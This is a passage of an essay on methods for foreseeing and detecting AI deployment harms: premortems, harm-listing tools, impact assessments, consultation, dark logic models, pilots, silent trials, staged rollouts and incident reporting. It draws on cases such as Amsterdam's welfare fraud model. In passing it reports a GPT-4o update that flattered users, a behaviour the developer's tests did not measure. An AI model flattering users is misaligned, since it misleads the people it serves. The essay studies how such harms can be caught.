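Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He was citing *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, people in that study gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the figure does not measure correctness.

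Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who believed an event had definitely happened gave longer explanations, with a larger share of specific incidents. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. A leader should therefore say that the project has failed, rather than that it might fail, but the date of the imaginary failure probably doesn't matter.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the whole premortem exercise in 2010 by having 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan for dealing with a security breach in university email. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in groups made no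 detectable difference to confidence. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and neither study could show that, because nobody carried out the plans.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closer to testing accuracy. The study gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan was based on a real project, so a panel of academics could check each team's list against the serious problems that the original planners had missed. Teams that used a premortem found more of these problems than teams that brainstormed, and more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. This is the best evidence that premortems help people find real problems, but the study had only about 20 teams, and they all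 worked on the same torpedo.

Records from working projects are less informative than they look. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviews 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The premortems took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks in all. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 74 per cent had come from a premortem. But the premortem took place before the other reviews, so that figure includes any risks the other reviews would also have found. The paper also compares the premortem risks only with the registers, not with what later went wrong.

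Finding a problem does not mean anyone will act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem were less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but they were also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They did no more to improve their results than people who had not done a premortem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that each listed about 18 reasons why their game might fail. Many said the design was too complicated, but few teams simplified it.

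A little evidence suggests that premortems improve performance. In timed field exercises with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military review, and they spent no longer planning. The cadets could see within the hour whether their plan had worked, which a team deploying AI usually can't.

An AI team may also need to change the question, because people told that their project has failed will probably imagine a product that nobody used. But Chicago's gunshot sensors sent alerts as intended, and Facebook's ranking increased the interactions it was meant to increase. It might be better to ask the team to imagine that the system has worked as planned for a year and has badly hurt somebody, though this version still needs testing.

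### Tools that list harms

Farsight, a tool developed at Google, works alongside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It finds news reports about past incidents related to the planned application. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people they might affect and the harms that could follow. Users can edit these suggestions.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered a system for detecting toxic text, using one of three aids assigned at random. One of these aids was a document that combined Microsoft's guide to thinking about harm with a published list of harm types. Finally, participants listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

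| Aid | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Full Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Shorter version with fewer suggestions | 14 | +3.00 |
| Document | 14 | −0.14 |

Before using Farsight, most people asked how the model might fail. Afterwards, more of them asked who would use it, who else it might affect and what one harm might lead to. But the last task came soon after the training and closely resembled the first, so the study does not show whether the habit lasted or carried over to other kinds of product.

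It also does not show whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, who did not know which aid each author had used, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and the average ratings did not change. However, the raters' agreement was barely better than chance (κ of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the ratings could easily have missed a real change in quality.

A longer list of possible harms can include more of the harms that happen and still be harder to use. Suppose a product will cause five harms. Without a tool, a team lists ten possible harms, including two of the five. With a tool, it lists 40, including four of the five, but the share of false alarms rises from 80% to 90%. If the team has time to investigate only ten items and chooses them at random from the longer list, it will investigate one real harm on average, compared with two from the shorter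 list. The tool helps only if the team can tell which items matter, and the Farsight raters could hardly agree on that.

Newer tools rely more on language models. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several, including AHA!, which generates examples of how a system's failures might hurt different people. In a 2023 test by AHA!'s developers, crowd workers and a language model were given the same scenarios, and together they identified a more varied set of possible harms than either did alone. *RiskLens* ranks past incidents by how closely they match a new product's technical, operational and user-facing features. This may help with a weakness of Farsight, whose users often found the incidents it showed them irrelevant.

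Language models can suggest kinds of harm that people tend to overlook. In the study for *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), people working without a tool were asked to list uses of an AI technology and the risks of those uses. They named mostly high-risk uses and hardly mentioned risks from how people interact with AI. But people can also accept a model's suggestions instead of thinking for themselves. In the study of *Privy* (2025), a tool for finding privacy risks, one participant deliberately wrote down their own ideas before looking at the model's. Another warned that less experienced colleagues might think "sure, this looks good" and accept whatever the model offered. Writing down ideas before consulting the model takes very little extra effort.

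Most of these trials also recruited volunteers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to sign up, so the results may not apply to colleagues who see no need for the exercise.

Hardly anyone has compared lists of predicted harms with what later happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) makes a related comparison between about 3,000 distinct risks, collected from the documentation of nearly 460,000 models on Hugging Face, academics' lists, and the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and academics about wider effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among reported incidents. This suggests that even long lists can miss whole categories of harm. But the paper does not compare any product's list with that product's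 own incidents, and incident databases have gaps too.

### Algorithmic impact assessments

An impact assessment makes this kind of thinking a formal, documented step. Canada has required one since 2020 for most new federal systems that make or help to make administrative decisions. Before launch, officials answer 65 questions about risk, such as what the decision concerns and whether people can reverse its effects. They answer another 41 about what they have done to reduce the risk. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter rules at higher levels. At the top two, a human must make the final decision. The department must publish the assessment's results.

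Suppose a system scores 54 per cent of the maximum for risk, which puts it on level three (51 to 75 per cent). If the department's answers about precautions earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the rules take 15 per cent off the risk score. The score drops to about 46 per cent, which is level two, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. This rewards officials for taking precautions, but the same officials fill in the form and may have a deadline to meet.

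Canadian departments have published only a few dozen of these assessments, while the first federal register of AI systems, in November 2025, had more than 400 entries. Many of those systems make no decisions about people and need no assessment, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rule. But outsiders have few examples from which to judge whether the process works.

The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most kinds of high-risk AI system. They will have to describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Banks that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health cover will have the same duty. All of them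 will then have to notify a regulator, but they will not need its approval. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone the rules for these systems until December 2027.

Free-text assessments can be very thin. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read 35 of the resulting papers. Some authors used the statement to promote their work, left the ethics to whoever might use their method, or counted only harms to companies. One paper said of a possible failure that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Others did better by admitting uncertainty or naming workers who might lose their jobs. Boyarskaya and colleagues also warn that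 a general checklist can limit what people think to look for.

No study seems to have compared similar AI projects with and without an assessment to see whether it changed the decision. Evidence from other fields is modest. Cashmore and colleagues reviewed research on environmental assessments in 2004 and concluded that they had limited influence on projects' design and approval. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how two US departments assessed privacy before putting radio chips in travel documents. The same law applied to both, but the Department of Homeland Security was much more thorough than the State Department. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this largely to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and standing within the department. Two departments are a tiny sample, but the comparison suggests that who carries out an assessment matters more than the form.

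For Robodebt, a question on such a form about how easily people could challenge a wrong debt might well have exposed the problem with asking for payslips from five years earlier. But officials had already falsely told the cabinet committee that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same, and they could have repeated that claim on the form.

### Asking the people affected

People affected by a system may know things that its developers would never think to ask about. Lam and colleagues (2022) tested this with 17 people without technical training, who examined a widely used model for detecting toxic comments. A tool used a small number of each participant's ratings to predict where that person would disagree with the model. The participants rediscovered faults that expert audits had already found and raised others that had received little attention. For example, the model missed veiled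 forms of hate and flagged slurs that the groups they once insulted have reclaimed. However, the participants were examining a finished model's output, which is easier than imagining a harm from a description.

Asking people what they think is more reliable than imagining it. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Respondents could choose between a human decision after a wait of, for example, eight weeks and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of a wrong rejection. Welfare recipients were more reluctant to choose AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Recipients judged non-recipients' views more accurately. The surveys measured attitudes, so they don't show which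 group would predict more of the harms that occur.

Adding people helps even if none of them is especially insightful. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001) reviewed studies in which several evaluators used the same method to look for usability problems, such as confusing menus, in the same product. Across these studies, the average overlap between any two evaluators' lists ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. A company that asks only one expert will miss much of what a second would have found. Evaluators probably agree no more about social harms than they do about usability problems.

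The main objection to participation is that organisations consult people and then ignore them. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American planning official, described a ladder of citizen participation that classed consultation as tokenism, because nothing obliges those in power to follow the advice. Amsterdam, for example, piloted a welfare fraud model over the objections of a council that represented welfare recipients. Consultation can still help if it uncovers a fault that the developers are glad to fix, but it is much less useful when participants object to the project itself.

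In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a process intended to give participants more influence. Developers who wanted medical images from a National Health Service collection would first write down the possible harms. They would then discuss these harms with patients and members of the public at a workshop, and revise the document. A committee would read it before deciding whether to release the images. The patients would not have a veto, but the developers would have a strong reason to answer them, because they could not train their models without the data.

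### Dark logic models

People who design public health programmes often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps that should lead from the programme to better health. In 2015 Bonell and colleagues proposed that designers also draw a *dark logic model*, which sets out the steps that could lead to harm. They suggested basing it on the results of similar programmes, advice from people who know the place, and theories of how people respond to their circumstances.

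Bonell and colleagues used the example of a programme in England for teenagers at risk of pregnancy, drug use or exclusion from school. Wiggins and colleagues reported in 2009 that 16 per cent of the girls who took part became pregnant, compared with 6 per cent in a similar group elsewhere. The programme may have increased the risk by bringing together vulnerable teenagers who could influence each other, or by making them feel that adults expected trouble. The teenagers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of the gap could have existed already. Bonell and colleagues also drew their dark logic model after they knew the result, which makes it much easier to identify how the harm occurred.

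The method suits AI deployments because it forces a team to say how a harm would come about. Suppose a school gives 14-year-olds a chatbot to help with mathematics homework:

| Step | Path to benefit | Path to harm | What the school could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pupil who is stuck asks for a hint | The pupil asks for the whole answer | How many conversations contain a full solution |
| 2 | The pupil solves the problem and practises more | The pupil copies the answer and practises less | Whether marks also rise in short tests without the chatbot |
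| 3 | The teacher sees from the homework who needs help | The homework looks fine, so the teacher moves on | Whether the teacher repeats fewer lessons |
| 4 | Exam marks rise | Exam marks fall | Results for users and non-users separately |

The third step reveals a harm to pupils who don't use the chatbot. Suppose nine pupils in a class do not understand percentages, and the teacher repeats a lesson whenever at least six pupils hand in poor homework. Without the chatbot, all nine do badly and she repeats the lesson. With it, five copy correct answers, only four do badly, and she moves on. A list of harms to users would omit those four, who did their own work and lost the lesson they needed.

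A real experiment supports the first two steps. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat version did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this loss. The invented school could therefore choose the second kind of chatbot before harming anyone.

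A dark logic model is limited to the steps the team thinks of, and no trial seems to have tested whether teams that draw one cause less harm. Its practical advantage over a list is that each step suggests something to measure and a place to intervene.

### Which causes the methods address

Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that people sometimes treat a failure to foresee harm as a moral lapse, when it could equally result from a lack of competence or from incentives. Most of these methods improve competence by correcting what Merton would have called ignorance or error.

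| Method | Cause it mainly addresses | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Error from a partial view, and doubts that people keep to themselves | A manager who hears the doubts and goes ahead |
| Harm-listing tool | Error from a partial view | Deciding which of many harms matter |
| Impact assessment | Error, and immediate interest if a launch depends on the result | Officials who assess their own project |
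| Participation | Ignorance of what affected people know, and basic values that they do not share | Organisations that are free to ignore the advice |
| Dark logic model | Error, and predictions or tools that change how people behave | Steps that nobody thinks of |

Basic values are harder to correct, partly because people who are sure their work does good may never start the exercise. *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* (Pang and Reinecke, 2023) reports that none of the 20 computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues routinely used any such method. Requiring everyone to do a premortem would at least make them take part. Outsiders who do not share a value are also more likely to question it, as the Royal Statistical Society's experts might have done if they had been willing to sign Ofqual's confidentiality agreement.

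Immediate interest played a part in eight of the fourteen cases compared earlier, and these methods do little to counter it. DSS's lawyers had warned about income averaging before Robodebt began, and OpenAI's testers had said the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. A longer list of possible harms would not have moved the budget deadline or made the user numbers less attractive. An organisation is more likely to change its decision if somebody with no stake in the launch can stop it, or if the organisation has committed beforehand to a limit on the harm it will accept.

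Such a limit works best as a number, because it has to be weighed against a target that is also a number. Before installing its sensors, Chicago could have decided to send fewer officers to each alert if the dispatch wait for other urgent callers rose by more than 30 seconds. It would then have had to measure the wait in the first few districts before extending the system to the rest.

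## Pilots, staged release and monitoring

An organisation that measures a system's effects in a few places before extending it relies less on predicting them. It assumes it has overlooked something and tries to find out what while it is still easy to change course.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to control a technology's harms. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been fairly easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. People can now measure the pollution,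 but changing the car means changing many other things that have come to depend on it.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and take little effort or money to undo. He also advised keeping other options open, and Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that many small units leave more options than a few large ones. The GPT-4o update met Collingridge's standard fairly well because OpenAI could reverse it within days, while Robodebt failed it badly because people waited years for their refunds.

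Croy objects that making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of which mistakes are likely. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have budgeted for monitoring it either. He concludes that most real cases lie between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Chicago's gunshot sensors were such a case, since planners could have known that the delay to other calls was worth measuring.

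Staged release applies Collingridge's advice to software. A developer might give a new version to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone, and check for problems at each step. This helps only if each stage lasts long enough for a harm to appear, but the GPT-4o rollout took two days. Software can also become hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

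### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of cases, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than caseworkers did. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

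The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. This mismatch can make a model flag far too many people. Suppose a feature appears in 60 per cent of applications that deserve investigation and 30 per cent of those that don't. In data split evenly between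 the two, an application with this feature has a 67 per cent chance of deserving investigation, which is above the threshold. If only 7 per cent of all applications deserve it, the chance is 13 per cent.

### Two measures of fairness

The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Another common measure is the false discovery rate, the percentage of flagged people whom the model was wrong to flag.

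The first two rows of this table show the rates Lighthouse Reports published for the city's original model, converted to numbers per 1,000 applicants. The third row shows a hypothetical correction in which the city sets a higher threshold for non-Dutch applicants, which removes 40 wrong flags and 40 correct ones.

| Group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False positive share | False discovery rate |
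|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 209 | 137 | 13.7% | 39.6% |
| Non-Dutch | 354 | 177 | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Non-Dutch, after the invented correction | 314 | 137 | 13.7% | 30.4% |

The original model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, because they were more likely to face a needless investigation. But flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so the model was unfair to them by the false discovery rate. The correction eliminates the first gap but widens the second from 6.3 to 9.2 percentage points. Something similar happened when the city adjusted the real model.

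The measures conflict because the groups differ in the share of applications that counted as deserving investigation. The published rates imply that this share was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't be equally fair by every measure, though a more accurate one could narrow several gaps at once. But city staff decided which cases deserved investigation. If they were harder on non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference came from their bias, and neither measure would reveal it.

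### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first ran Smart Check on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to flag people wrongly if they were not Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

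To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as deserving investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases they did the reverse. In tests, the new model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said that the system treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

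The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's pages say it began in April. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one found a real problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would fit the mismatch in the training data, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

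openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, gives a more favourable account. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports had the city's aggregate results and published its analysis, so its account of the investigations carries more weight. Yet "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of them, a gap as large as 22 per cent would arise by chance about one time in six. A higher rate of wrong flags would make chance a less likely explanation. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no comparison group for those months.

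### Which safeguards worked

Several safeguards had missed the problem or could not have found it. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Leaving out nationality and gender did not prevent bias, and neither did choosing a model that staff could inspect. A test whose results had no consequences revealed the first bias, and the live pilot showed that the correction had not eliminated bias.

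The people the model would score had objected much earlier. In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought that using age was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other features from the model and went ahead with the plan.

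Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city (not the Frank de Zwart who drew the table of consequences), warned that reweighting might leave biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. Neither he nor the council seems to have predicted that the model would become biased against Dutch applicants. But their main objection, which no pilot could have answered, was that the city should not judge vulnerable people in this way at all, whichever group the bias was against.

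In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The pilot served its purpose, although some of the people it wrongly flagged may have gone through a stressful investigation as a result.

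### Silent trials

Hospitals can often run a silent trial, like the one for the second Epic sepsis model, to test a model on live cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at a Toronto children's hospital to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on ultrasound images held back from training, but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial on 523 kidneys in 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of them had trouble with the right kidney, but adjusting for this raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, which the team would probably not have foreseen in a premortem. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs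 raised the AUROC to 0.85, and the retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

Most failures are less dramatic. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches medical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the real events and raises few false alarms, was 0.92 for current side effects in old notes and between 0.72 and 0.79 in three months of silent use. Part of the drop may be because the later figures also covered the cause and certainty of each event. Performance does not always drop. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did about as well in six months of silent use as in earlier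 tests.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a system, because they never see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software, lists this as a safety advantage, since radiologists could not defer to output they hadn't seen. But the evaluation also couldn't measure whether they would defer to it if they saw it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy, but far fewer looked at how people would work with the tool.

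Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a third stage, in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system in random order. With the system, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the staff's answers were correct more often. Few products reach this stage. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

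### Randomised rollouts

An organisation can learn how a system affects people by choosing at random who gets it first. Because random choice makes the groups similar, a later difference between them is probably the system's effect. The organisation can randomise individual cases or the order in which whole offices or districts receive the system. If Chicago had drawn lots among its 12 districts, researchers would have worried less about other policies introduced at the same time. But the city had a good reason to start with the most violent districts, and a lottery would have made some of them wait.

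Child protection agencies in the United States have run two large experiments of this kind. In one of them, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether the workers who decided which reports to investigate could see an algorithm's risk score for each of 4,681 children. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 per cent, and the benefits were greater for historically disadvantaged groups. A test of the algorithm's accuracy could not have shown this, because the result depended on how the workers used the score.

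The other experiment covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that when supervisors saw a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. But wrongly taking a child from its parents is a serious harm, and fewer referrals do not show how the children fared in foster care.

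Like Amsterdam, the agencies deployed a risk score for a sensitive decision about vulnerable families, and the measured effects were mostly good. These results matter for any general judgement about AI in welfare, and people who had read only about the scandals might not have expected them.

### What short tests miss

A test can miss an effect because it ends too soon. *Better Together?* shows no reduction in harm among children referred in the trial's last quarter, possibly because too little time remained for hospital visits to occur. After the trial, the agency used the tool for every new referral, which weakened any later comparison. Chicago's slower responses also took months to appear.

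Small tests miss rare harms. If a harm does not occur in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A pilot of 1,600 applications with no disasters is therefore compatible with a rate of one disaster in every 533 applications. At that rate, a national system handling a million applications a year would cause about 1,900 disasters annually.

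Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the system, as when AI made cover letters useless as evidence of ability. Detecting them takes an experiment run in many places over a long time, like the French one on job counselling.

Tests also miss harms that nobody measures. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and that reweighting had made this worse. The city said after publication that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update similarly did not measure flattery.

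Some of these gaps can be filled after launch. An organisation could withhold the system from a small, randomly chosen group for a year or two, which would reveal slow effects and show what would have happened without it. That group may miss out on a benefit, so the organisation should end the comparison once the answer is clear. It is hard to say how often anyone runs such comparisons with medical AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine use.

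### Reporting incidents and near misses

Monitoring will not catch a harm that nobody thought to measure, but someone who sees the harm can report it. American aviation has had a confidential system for such reports since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

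The aviation regulator pays for the reporting system, but NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the body that can suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong or nearly did. NASA's analysts may call them for details, then remove their names and send out warnings about urgent hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

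The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has exposed many particular hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings. It is much harder to show how many lives it has saved. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft also gained better engines, collision warnings and ground-proximity alarms. Researchers can't infer the number of lives saved from the number of reports either, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may reflect more danger or more willingness to report it.

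AI has no incident-reporting system of comparable size. Public incident databases rely mainly on journalists, who rarely hear about near misses. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell regulators about serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers will usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys, so it has little practical force in late 2026.

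Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days.

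Under these laws, companies report serious harm to an authority that may punish them, whereas in the aviation system NASA asks individuals to report small mistakes and protects them when they do. The laws may establish responsibility after a disaster, but they probably won't collect most of the near-miss reports that could have prevented it.

### Who can stop a deployment

A warning is useful only if someone gives it and someone with authority acts on it, but many people keep quiet. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 85 per cent recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise a concern with their boss. They commonly feared being seen as troublemakers or thought that speaking up would make no difference.

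Safety records are also hard to interpret when people don't report mistakes. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had higher recorded error rates, probably because their members felt safer discussing mistakes. A company that rewards managers for low incident counts may therefore get fewer reports without having fewer incidents.

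Warnings do not help if the people who receive them want to launch anyway. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The same failure occurred in Robodebt, when the department expanded the scheme despite what the pilot had shown.

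Some hospitals have let junior staff stop their seniors. In a Michigan programme to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins, nurses could halt a non-emergency procedure if a doctor skipped a checklist step. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The programme changed several things at once and had no control group, so it is unclear how much the nurses' authority contributed. When English hospitals tried a similar programme, infections also fell, but researchers could not distinguish the fall from a trend already under way.

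In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink, the official who stopped Smart Check, had not built it and would have had to defend it in public. He told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The Participation Council had more at stake than he did, but could only advise. Even the city council did not learn of the pilot until the month it was due to start.

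Stopping a system also has consequences, because something else has to do its job. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, even though the city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on those biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.
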